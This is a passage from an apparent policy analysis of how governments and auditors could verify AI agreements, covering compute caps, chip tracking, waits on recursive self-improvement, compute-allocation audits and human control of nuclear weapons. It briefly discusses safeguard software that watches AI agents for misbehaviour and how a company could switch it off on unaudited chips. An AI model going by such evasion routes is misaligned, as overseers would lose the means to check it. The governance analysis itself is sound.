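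Rewards for whistleblowing do not help if a state guards its engineers so closely that they cannot contact anyone. Regular private interviews would at least give those engineers a chance to report violations. Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of verification: whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence, security features inside chips, network monitors, and sensors such as power meters. They want each layer, when fully developed, to be able to verify compliance without the others, so that a cheater has to defeat all six.

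Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 29,000-chip run. They base this on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more. Their main remedy is to prevent hidden sites from getting new chips. If tracking at the factories works, the Verifier mainly has to find chips that were already missing when the agreement began, and those chips gradually become obsolete.

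### What works today

The published estimates of readiness measure different things. Wasil and colleagues considered how much research each method still needed. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long many of them would take to implement with strong political support.

| Method | A way around it | Research still needed (Wasil and colleagues) | Time needed (Scher and Thiergart) |
|---|---|---|---|
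| Satellite images | Underground sites, hidden cooling | States already use them | Under 1 year |
| Customs records | Home-made or older chips | The US already monitors chip exports | No estimate used here |
| Counting chips on site | Moving or swapping chips | Inspectors have the skills but need standards | Under 1 year |
| Location tracking | Extracting a chip's key | More work on hardware | 2–4 years |
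| Monitoring processors beside chips | Back doors, tampering | More work on hardware and software | 1–2 years to develop, then about a year to fit |

The short time estimates for chip counting assume that a government opens its data centres, and negotiating that access may take longer than building any device. The estimates also give little indication of whether a method would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues think methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but they expect states to be able to get around chip monitoring until research makes substantial progress.

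Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites, partly because they include a crude fallback of cutting the power if inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. This works technically, but a government may refuse to shut down a data centre that its economy depends on. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, and allow five years of serious effort before rules on data centres become verifiable.

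Current pilots are closer to these cautious views. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project by the American start-up to monitor two servers with eight H100s each. The system is meant to show where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. A government-funded institute will try to break it without showing Lucid its plans beforehand, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

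One of the project's targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. That would help to spot a large false declaration, but in a network of 290,000 chips, a 10% error could hide the entire 29,000-chip run. Lucid itself says that the system isn't good enough for a treaty and that nobody has yet worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips. The system also can't detect undeclared chips.

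Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot of recomputation with network monitors on a rack of H200s. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo reviewed the field itself and found good progress on the algorithms, but rated physical security, the installation of monitors and the security of the recomputation servers as "not on track". Work on attacking recomputation systems to find their weaknesses had not started. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free access to a test site in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California. The site so far has one cabinet and no guaranteed AI chips.

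If governments signed a compute agreement this year, they could register and count chips, admit inspectors, install cameras, restrict network connections and protect whistleblowers. They could not yet rely on a sealed device to prove to a hostile state what a chip had computed.

### Better algorithms and scattered chips

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous model halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^25, which about 3,600 chips could supply in 100 days. A cap still set at 10^26 FLOP would permit that training run.

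The parties can lower the threshold, but then they have to find smaller runs. Scher's team already wants to monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, the number in Lucid's pilot. Such a cluster could exceed the team's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. Lowering the threshold weakens chip tracking less than satellite searches, because inspectors follow every chip, not just large collections. Chip tracking still becomes more expensive as more organisations can afford a forbidden run, and eventually gaming processors, which these proposals mostly leave out, would be enough for one. A compute cap is therefore more likely to provide temporary protection than permanent protection, unless the parties also slow the research that improves algorithms.

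If an agreement exempts small sites, a developer could use distributed training to split a large run across several of them. An exemption for sites with fewer than 5,000 chips would spare universities and small companies a lot of inspections, but six exempt sites with 4,900 chips each could together carry out the 10^26 run. Drafters can close the loophole by counting all the chips an owner controls, wherever they are, and by restricting fast connections between exempt sites.

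A state could also train in a slow or wasteful way that companies now find uneconomical, and Scher and Thiergart warn against ruling this out. They suggest that verification should aim to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A 100-day run would then last over 27 years. If network limits made it take only five times as long, it would finish in less than a year and a half, which may still be worthwhile for a state whose rival has stopped.

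### When less compute is still dangerous

The size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A developer can let a finished model do more computing when it answers, and can also train it further for a particular task, which could create a dangerous ability without another large run. Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to carry out the original training run.

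Scher's team proposes prohibiting further training above 10^23 FLOP. Just 100 of the chips in the example could reach that limit in 29 days. Satellites won't find a site that small, and a data centre could easily hide the work among its ordinary business. Cankaya therefore argues that checking a model's total FLOP, or even the split between training and inference, isn't enough. He wants a record that can identify every calculation an AI model performs, so that inspectors can check a sample against whatever rules the parties have agreed. This would cover far more of the danger, but it would require monitors on the traffic that governments and companies most want to keep secret.

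Compute can still determine which developers to examine more closely. Large training runs are expensive and fairly few, and the most capable new models have usually come from them. An agreement could require outside tests of any model trained with compute above a threshold, with repeat tests after substantial further training. The compute check would establish that the developer had not left a large model off the list of models to be tested, and the evaluators would judge whether the model was dangerous.

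## Limiting the pace of AI research

A cap on training compute leaves a company free to use the rest of its chips for research, and better algorithms gradually make small training runs as dangerous as the forbidden ones. A pacing agreement tries to slow the work that leads to more capable models. It could limit:

- the share of a company's compute that goes to *capabilities research*, the work of making models better at what they do
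- the use of new models inside the company, where they can help to build their successors
- the research itself, by prohibiting particular experiments or methods.

Delaying a model's public release isn't pacing in this sense because, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. The company can still use the model privately to build the next one.

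Capability and danger are hard to measure, which makes it hard to limit them directly, as a drafter might prefer to do. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would ideally have outside assessors keep each company below a stated level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. But its *How to pace the US frontier* concedes that nobody could prove an assessor's judgement was biased, whereas a false claim about compute is easier to expose.

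### A letter and a speed limit

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In automated development, AI models write the code, run the experiments and may eventually choose which experiments to run. IFP objects that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies.

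On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation that includes one such policy, a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement* (the use of AI models to build better AI models). He thinks AI may soon be capable of doing this with no human involved, which he calls dangerous for any company to attempt. His proposed law could make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to work on its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

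Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its work on security and alignment isn't good enough by then. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies wait much longer, at least nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research.

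How much a mandatory wait slows AI research depends on how fast the research has become. Suppose automation had made it possible for a model to build its successor in 30 days, and each generation had to wait before starting work.

| Wait before a new model can help | Days per generation | Generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12 |
| 14 days | 44 | 8 |
| 60 days | 90 | 4 |
| 90 days | 120 | 3 |
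| Nine months | About 300 | 1 |

If building a successor took a year instead, a 90-day wait would cut the pace by only a fifth. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically would expect the rule to have little effect on them. The actual slowdown would be somewhat smaller than the table shows, since developers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

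Such a rule also needs to define a new model. Anthropic's wait applies to newly trained models that advance the frontier, which leaves room for judgement. A company could keep training an old model in small steps and say that no single step advanced the frontier. A firmer clause would restart the wait whenever a model had received more than a set amount of further training, and would require the company to register a hash of the model on the day the training ended.

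Both tests suggest that rivals shouldn't rely on an unverified agreement to wait before using new models. An engineer's use of a new model leaves no trace outside the company, and a company that cheated while its competitors waited could gain weeks on them with every generation of models.

### Accounting for a company's compute

A *verified compute allocation disclosure* is a regular report of how a company divides its compute among different uses, with an outside auditor to check it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose producing one in four steps:

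1. *Log every workload.* The company records how many hours each job ran on its chips, who started it, and which model, code or data it used. Entries for research jobs also point to any further jobs and AI agents they started. Entries for customers' requests show whether the exchanges feed into training.
2. *Classify the workloads.* The company converts the hours of different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate capabilities research from everything else, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
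3. *Publish the totals.* Every two weeks, for example, the company reports each share, its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research, which it picks at random in proportion to their compute.
4. *Audit the report.* An outside auditor verifies it.

Converting chip-hours into a common unit can substantially change the share of compute attributed to research. Suppose a company serves customers with 100,000 old chips and does research on 100,000 new ones, each 2.5 times as fast. Research then accounts for half of the company's chip-hours but 71% of its computing power. Dean and Larsen therefore want the company to publish its conversion ratios.

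In one illustration with invented figures, a company that isn't limiting the pace of its research devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities research. That figure appears to combine 64% for the research itself with 2% for customer requests that feed back into training. When the company limits its pace, the share falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The company would recover part of the cost of complying by selling much of the compute it no longer used for research.

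The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. This is only a rough comparison, because the estimate is a share of spending and doesn't separate safety research from capabilities research, so it couldn't show whether Anthropic was keeping to a 20% cap. Anthropic also says in the filing that customers want more computing than it can supply, which supports the idea that a company could sell the computing it took away from research.

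Investors can sue over false statements in financial reports, and Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to carry similar liability. They suggest first including the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving them as soon as possible to financial reports or putting them under a law with stronger penalties. SB 53 would be a weak start because its fines are small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that a company may submit one document for the law and follow another.

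Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could lie, or that employees could hide work from them. A report can also become inaccurate without a deliberate lie, because staff who know that a cap is close have a reason to classify doubtful projects as harmless or to move work onto another company's chips. The 30 project descriptions would help somewhat. If 5% of the supposedly harmless compute were really capabilities research, the sample would have a 79% chance of including some of it. But the company writes the descriptions, and somebody would still have to recognise the misclassified research.

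### What a 6% error would permit

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to defeat it. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This estimate rests on argument rather than an audit, and they don't specify in their headline claim what the 6% is a share of. The answer considerably affects how much a company that reports 20% could hide.

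| If the 6% is a share of | Largest true share of capabilities research |
|---|---|
| The compute it reports as capabilities research | 21.2% |
| The compute it reports under every other use | 24.8% |
| All of its compute | 26% |

In the last case, which is the safest for a drafter to assume, the company could do 30% more capabilities research than it reported. If it owned 500,000 chips, the hidden 6% would be 30,000 chips, slightly more than the 29,000 that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

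An audit of that quality could still confirm a deep cut, because 26% is far below 66%, but not a small one. A company that promised to go from 66% to 62% could report 62% and change nothing. The audit would also work poorly for a very low cap. If a company could use only 5% of its compute for capabilities research, a hidden 6% would bring the true share to more than double the cap. A clause should therefore state the permitted error as a share of total compute and leave a margin for it. To keep the true share at or below 20%, the parties would have to set the reported limit at 14%.

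### Does every pacing rule need a full account?

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing rule less drastic than switching off the chips depends on a verified account of how companies allocate their compute. He reasons that a company can break almost any of these rules on chips that auditors don't know about or can't inspect.

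A rule that companies must wait before using a new model internally is hard to verify. Auditors may watch a company's main data centre and find no sign of the model while engineers run it somewhere else. The company could also let an outside customer do AI research with the model and then use the results itself.

Lifland extends the argument to rules about safeguards. If a company must run software that watches its AI agents for misbehaviour, an auditor who finds the software working on every known machine still can't rule out that somebody has turned it off on other chips. The rule also needs a consequence, such as a halt to training until the safeguard is in place, and confirming a halt means confirming that none of the company's data centres is training a model. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

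If a company might hide forbidden work, auditors need to know about all its chips, but they don't always need a full account of what each chip did. For example, to enforce a rule that nobody may run a certain model before 1 March, auditors need an inventory of the chips and a way to recognise the model on a sample of machines. They don't need to divide the remaining work into safety research, capabilities research and customer service.

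Exemptions make the check harder. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work, so an auditor who found the new model running would have to judge whether it was being used for safety work. Removing the exemption would make the rule easier to check but delay safety work on the model where it is most needed. A compromise would allow safety work only on listed machines whose logs the auditor can read.

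Other promises, such as not starting a frontier model's first training run before January, need even less verification. That run occupies a large part of a company's chips for weeks, and many employees know when it starts. Embedded evaluators who could read the schedules and talk to staff would probably notice if Anthropic started early, provided the companies gave them the access they promised.

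The law can also replace some of the checking. The AI Futures Project thinks that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to verify even the shares of compute if the government imposes harsh penalties, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access. It expects embedded auditors and government enforcement to be enough for rules within the United States. An agreement between rival states would need more, including monitors on network connections and a search for undeclared chips.

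Rules that set a percentage make a full account hardest to avoid, because both the total and the part have to be right. Lifland has a further reason for wanting such rules. If companies delay training runs but continue their research, they build up unused improvements. Progress then comes in a burst when training resumes, and a foreign rival may steal the improvements in the meantime. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a run that started six weeks late would achieve as much as a run on the original date with 8% more compute. A year's delay would have the same effect as doubling the compute.

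### When safety research improves capabilities

A cap on capabilities research gives companies a reason to call their work safety research, and often the work is both. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research and became one of the methods that made chatbots commercially useful.

Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit they can't draw a precise line, but think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't make large advances with compute outside the category. This broad definition makes mislabelling less rewarding, but it also means some of the most useful safety work would compete with product development for the same 20%.

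The AI Futures Project proposes that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and that they publish the code and results of that research. This would largely avoid the need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would pay for the compute and then give the benefits to its competitors, so an auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

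Requiring publication may also push safety research onto older systems, where the results matter less, because a company won't want to test safety methods on its best model if it then has to reveal how the model works. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt some code, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers appeal to auditors for more secrecy. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

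Even safety research done in good faith would weaken the cap on capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that using 25% of compute for safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% for capabilities research. Since its proposal allows only 5% for capabilities research, that would double the effective amount. The assumption is a guess, but it shows how a company could stay within every numerical limit and still advance capabilities faster than the parties intended.

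### Restricting the research itself

Some proposals would prohibit research that advances frontier AI, wherever it takes place. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could tell whether anyone was doing banned research, but leaves open which research to ban. The paper lists 28 verification mechanisms in four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
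|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Research needs few chips and leaves few physical traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance registration of research plans | Covers only organisations that inspectors know about |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, classifying what models are working on | Covers only chips that inspectors monitor |
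| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Protecting algorithms, data and models that can do AI research | Delays violations but can't show that none has occurred |

Five of the 28 mechanisms, including all of the last group, make violations less likely or make other mechanisms work better, but don't verify anything in the usual sense.

Ideas are harder to control than chips because a researcher can develop one without any equipment and carry it in her head. Testing it usually takes a computer, but often a small one. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight of the chips in the earlier 10^26 FLOP example could do that amount of computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could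 reliably find every cluster this small, and calls such clusters effectively undetectable.

Small experiments usually aren't enough for a cheater, because many ideas that work in them fail in large ones, and the benefit of some important innovations changes with the size of the training run. To find out which ideas are worth using, researchers need larger experiments, which are easier to detect. To benefit fully from a discovery, the cheater also has to train a large model with it. Scher particularly likes reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips for previously undisclosed methods. A secret laboratory might still make discoveries, but it would have trouble using them in the world's largest data centres.

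Interviews and informants could also reveal violations. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. Governments could reward informants, as the United States does for financial whistleblowers, to whom it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also expects criminal penalties to reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls that figure speculative.

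These methods become weaker as AI takes over the research. A covert project now needs both chips and rare experts, any of whom might reveal it. If AI models could do the experts' work, the project would need mainly chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if such models already exist when an agreement begins. But automation would also help inspectors, because closely monitoring AI models raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

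Governments could start quickly with interviews, whistleblower protection, traditional intelligence and signed statements from employees, but most methods of checking what chips are doing need much more development. Signed statements would do little against a competent cheater. Inspection rights may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

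A research ban is also easier to abuse than a limit on chips. Scher warns that governments could use the powers that enforce a ban for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. An agreement would be easier to verify and less intrusive if it restricted large experiments and the use of new methods in large training runs, but not what individual researchers think about or test on a few machines.

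### Should anyone slow down yet?

Amodei thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that companies used the time to work on alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

IFP finds some support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and a simple METR forecast suggests that more than 99% of AI research tasks could be automated by 2032. It is less clear that automation has sped up progress. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent Mythos models moved capabilities onto a higher trend, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR's November study found a speedup at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check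 most of the evidence.

Faster AI research could leave less time to prepare for cyber and biological attacks, reduce human oversight and concentrate power in one company. IFP considers these dangers plausible but hard to evaluate. Slowing down could also delay the economic growth and new treatments for disease that more advanced AI could bring. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of limiting the pace outweigh the downsides.

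IFP prefers to prepare now and decide later. Governments would define the automated research activities likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. They would encourage a company to move compute and staff into safety work, or into spreading existing AI more widely, only if it crossed a threshold. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The preparations include transparency laws, test sites for verification equipment and a data centre built to be fully verifiable. IFP worries that without preparation a frightened public might demand a cruder measure, such as a general ban on new data centres.

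Verification tools take years to develop and would also serve other agreements. These are strong reasons to build them before anyone agrees on a pace, but weaker reasons to postpone every limit. A government may not know that a company has crossed a threshold until months later, and the AI Futures Project warns that the government might change its mind by then. The group's members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively today, but they all favour trying moderate limits now to learn how to run them.

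Others reject Amodei's plan for opposite reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that it gives officials a kill switch without explaining who would control them, and that costly rules would protect the leading companies from competition. The US congressman Greg Casar thinks a slowdown would not be enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

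The danger of losing to China may be smaller than it looks. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would therefore slow them as well. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. If that is right, the United States could slow its own companies for a while without verifying anything in China. The AI Futures Project thinks it could do this for about a year at most, and that a longer slowdown would need an agreement with China.

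An American law limiting the pace of AI research isn't imminent. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Donald Trump opposes both pacing and any binding regulation of AI. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House, where the Democrats will have at least 250 seats, and 67 in the Senate, where they will have at least 56.

Competition law makes a voluntary agreement between companies risky. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an existing law protecting some joint research would offer only partial protection. A company can avoid most of that risk by setting its own limit, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but it can drop that limit whenever a rival gets too close.

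## Sorting the clauses of one agreement

Suppose the United States and China were negotiating an agreement with eight clauses. Each government would promise to report serious AI incidents, share safety research, require its developers to publish their safety policies, and admit evaluators before a developer releases a powerful model. It would also promise to declare training runs above 10^26 FLOP, prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP, limit capabilities research to 20% of each developer's compute, and keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is invented, but each clause resembles something that a government, company or researcher has proposed.

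| Clause | Gain from a secret breach | How visible a breach is | Least checking that would do | Does that checking exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Small if the other side would notice anyway, larger for an accident inside a laboratory | Visible only if the incident has an outside victim | None, if nobody treats silence as proof of safety | Not needed, but the channel itself needs staff and a threshold |
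| Share safety research | Small | The receiver can't see what the sender withheld | The receiver tries out the methods it gets | Yes |
| Publish safety policies | Very small | Anyone can see that a document is missing | Somebody looks at the websites | Yes |
| Admit evaluators before release | Moderate: an earlier release, or one that a test would have stopped | A missing evaluation is visible, a superficial one isn't | Each country's own evaluators use shared tests, and the other side repeats them after release | In part |
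| Declare runs above 10^26 FLOP | Large, because of the prohibition in the next row | Low if the run is at small or hidden sites | A chip registry, inspections and a search for undeclared sites | Registry and inspections yes, given access. A reliable search no |
| Prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP | Very large | Fairly high, because the run is so big | The same, plus an account of how large clusters spend their time | In part |
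| Cap research compute at 20% | Large | Very low, since forbidden work looks like permitted work | A full account of each developer's compute that the rival can trust | No |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear use | Usually small, larger for a state that fears a surprise attack | Almost none | No known check would do | No |

Reporting, sharing and publishing could begin without verification. Neither government should rely on the prohibition or the research cap without it, because a rival that cheated could gain a lasting lead.

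The prohibition is much easier to check than the research cap. With the chips from the earlier 10^26 FLOP example, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 290,000 chips for 100 days and draw about 290 megawatts. Even if a state split the run among ten sites, each would draw 29 megawatts, well above the threshold for reliable satellite detection. A state that spread the run over a full year would have a better chance of hiding it, because it would need only 79,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site of that size.

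### Evaluators who stay at home

Neither country is likely to let the other's evaluators into its laboratories, so each would use its own evaluators. Each government would have to trust the other's findings until it could test the released model itself.

Testing is easiest with Chinese models, because many of the best have open weights, which anyone can download and test with the safeguards removed. In 2025 CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models without needing China's cooperation. The leading American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China. The clause could therefore require American companies to give Chinese government testers a customer account on the day of release. The companies would worry about testers using the answers to train a copy of the model (distillation), but a limit on the number of questions would reduce that risk, since a safety test needs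 far fewer answers.

Repeating a test helps only if both sides run the same one. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments are meant to share testing methods in their dialogue, which would be a useful start.

A later test doesn't help a government that must rely on the result before release, and it can't cover a model that the developer never releases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with a stronger check. An international technical body would evaluate models at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. Other countries might receive a summary of the results, but no access to the model. The body would use the tests to judge whether the treaty's compute thresholds were still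 low enough, so a false result could undermine the whole treaty. No other clause in the eight-clause agreement depends on a model passing its evaluation, so the lighter check is enough there.

### A declaration beside a prohibition

The duty to declare large training runs needs far more checking if the same agreement also limits training, even though the wording of the clause is the same. Without those limits, the duty would be a confidence-building measure. A state that hid a run would keep its plans secret, but its rival would have given up nothing in return. With the prohibition, a hidden run might be the first part of a forbidden one, and the rival has stopped its own largest runs.

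The declarations also make the prohibition easier to enforce. A developer that declares a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP can expect inspectors to ask whether it stopped there. Without a declaration, inspectors might not learn of the run until it had passed the limit.

The hardest part is finding a site that nobody declared. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would allow *challenge inspections*, short-notice visits to places where a party suspects a breach. Once the treaty's executive council calls for one, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search vehicles that leave it, which would make it hard to remove the evidence. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so a site with 29,000 chips would have some 470 tonnes of servers to move. The operator could erase the software in minutes, but the undeclared chips would still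 be a breach.

The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. If there were 60 suspicious buildings and one of them held a secret cluster, inspecting 20 of them at random would have a one-in-three chance of finding it. Good intelligence would improve the odds by shortening the list. A more serious weakness is that the council must approve every inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block inspections of its own territory. An agreement that relied on these visits would need to remove that veto, or at least allow one side to suspend its own limits if the other used it.

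### Human control that nobody has defined

All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. But the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing the principle. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) also identifies the lack of shared definitions as an obstacle.

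Small differences in wording can change what a state has promised. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for informing the president's decisions on nuclear use as well as for executing them. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement covers only the decision itself. Suppose a president ordered a launch because an automatic warning system reported incoming missiles, and no human had checked its output. He would have kept the promise he shares with China but arguably broken the broader American one. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* counts it as a win that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts in 2024, but wouldn't call it an agreement.

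The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 is looser still. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called only in general terms for keeping AI under human control and did not mention the rule on military decisions that Bessent had described. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

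Herbert Lin of Stanford University thinks such monitoring is impossible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025), he argues that states shouldn't rely on mutual promises to give up AI in their nuclear forces, because nobody can verify them and some uses may be valuable. He would have each state restrain itself, for example by preferring uses that leave people time to review the output and systems that its officers can still operate if the AI fails. This is a strong argument against giving up a useful capability in exchange for a rival's promise, but a weaker one against a promise that each side would want to keep anyway. Such a promise carries little risk as long as neither side relaxes a precaution because of it.

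Breaking a related promise would leave more evidence. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a rule against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The victim of such an attack might find traces of the intrusion, whereas outsiders cannot see a country's launch procedures. But the victim might not know whether a person had ordered the attack. A rule against all cyberattacks on these systems would avoid that question, although proving who was responsible would still be difficult and both militaries might refuse to sign.

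Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Even an exact definition wouldn't make the nuclear clause verifiable. The drafters could put the clause in a separate declaration, so that nobody mistakes it for a promise that inspectors have checked.

### The same clauses under one regulator

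If the parties were American AI companies and a federal regulator enforced the agreement, the nuclear clause would no longer apply, because companies don't decide when to use nuclear weapons. The clauses on publishing policies and sharing research would hardly change.

The evaluation clause would change most. A regulator can order a company to admit evaluators and let them read internal messages, and can punish evaluators who leak what they learn. The evaluators could examine a model before its release and investigate the company's other unreleased models. Finding enough qualified people would probably be harder than getting access.

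The regulator could also check the two training clauses much more easily than a foreign government could. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, a company that secretly bought 29,000 chips would have to hide about $900 million in spending from its accountants, suppliers and lenders. A government could hide the same sum in a secret military budget. The company might rent chips abroad instead, so the regulator would also need records from foreign cloud providers.

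The research cap would become checkable, within a margin for audit error, because the company would have to open its accounts to an auditor who answers to the regulator.

Incident reporting would need more checking between a regulator and a company than between the two governments. The regulator might order the company to withdraw a product because of an incident report, so the company has a stronger reason to hide incidents. The regulator would therefore need the power to examine the company's records and to protect employees who report incidents.

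Fist and colleagues describe two bills in Congress that would supply part of this system. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, state whether each incident involved internal use of a model, and send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would cover some models that a company never releases, including a model that shows without prompting that it can greatly speed up AI research. These duties would give a regulator more information, but it would still need a way to find what a company had left out.

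### Two ways to misjudge a clause

A negotiator can lose a useful deal by demanding verification for a clause that doesn't need it, or can omit verification from a clause that others will rely on. Which mistake is worse depends on how much a party would lose by complying while the other side cheated.

Let B be the benefit of a clause if the other side keeps it, H the harm if the other side secretly breaks it, and q the chance that it does. Signing without verification is better than having no clause when

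(1 − q)B > qH

or, put another way, when q is below B/(B + H). Suppose that an incident channel has a benefit of 10 and that a rival's silence does a harm of 1. The channel is then worth having unless the chance of cheating is above 91%. If a research cap has the same benefit, but a harm of 30 when the rival cheats, the limit is 25%.

Now suppose the chance of cheating is 40%. Intrusive inspections would prevent all cheating, but demanding them would make the other side refuse the clause 60% of the time.

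| Clause | Average value without verification | Average value if a party insists on inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 5.6 | 4 |
| Research cap | −6 | 4 |

Negotiators should insist on inspections for the cap but not for the channel. The numbers are invented, and real negotiators would disagree about all of them, but these are the quantities they should estimate.

One sign of unnecessary verification is that nobody can name a decision that would change if the inspectors found a breach. Another is that the inspections would expose secrets that matter more than the clause. A third is that the people who keep asking for stricter checks would oppose the agreement anyway, as some opponents of a test ban did after the 1963 talks.

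A lack of needed verification is easiest to spot in budgets and plans, for example when a defence ministry cancels a programme because it trusts a rival's promise. Another warning sign is that one side assumes its rival would gain as little from cheating as it would itself, as American officials did when they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention. Drafters should also worry if they can't say who would discover a breach, or if the two sides describe the same promise differently at home.

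A government can also start relying on an agreement after signing it. It might join the incident channel without relying on it, hear nothing alarming for three years, and then cut the budget of the team that watches for foreign AI attacks. The channel would then need verification, even if it didn't when the government joined.

### What should come first?

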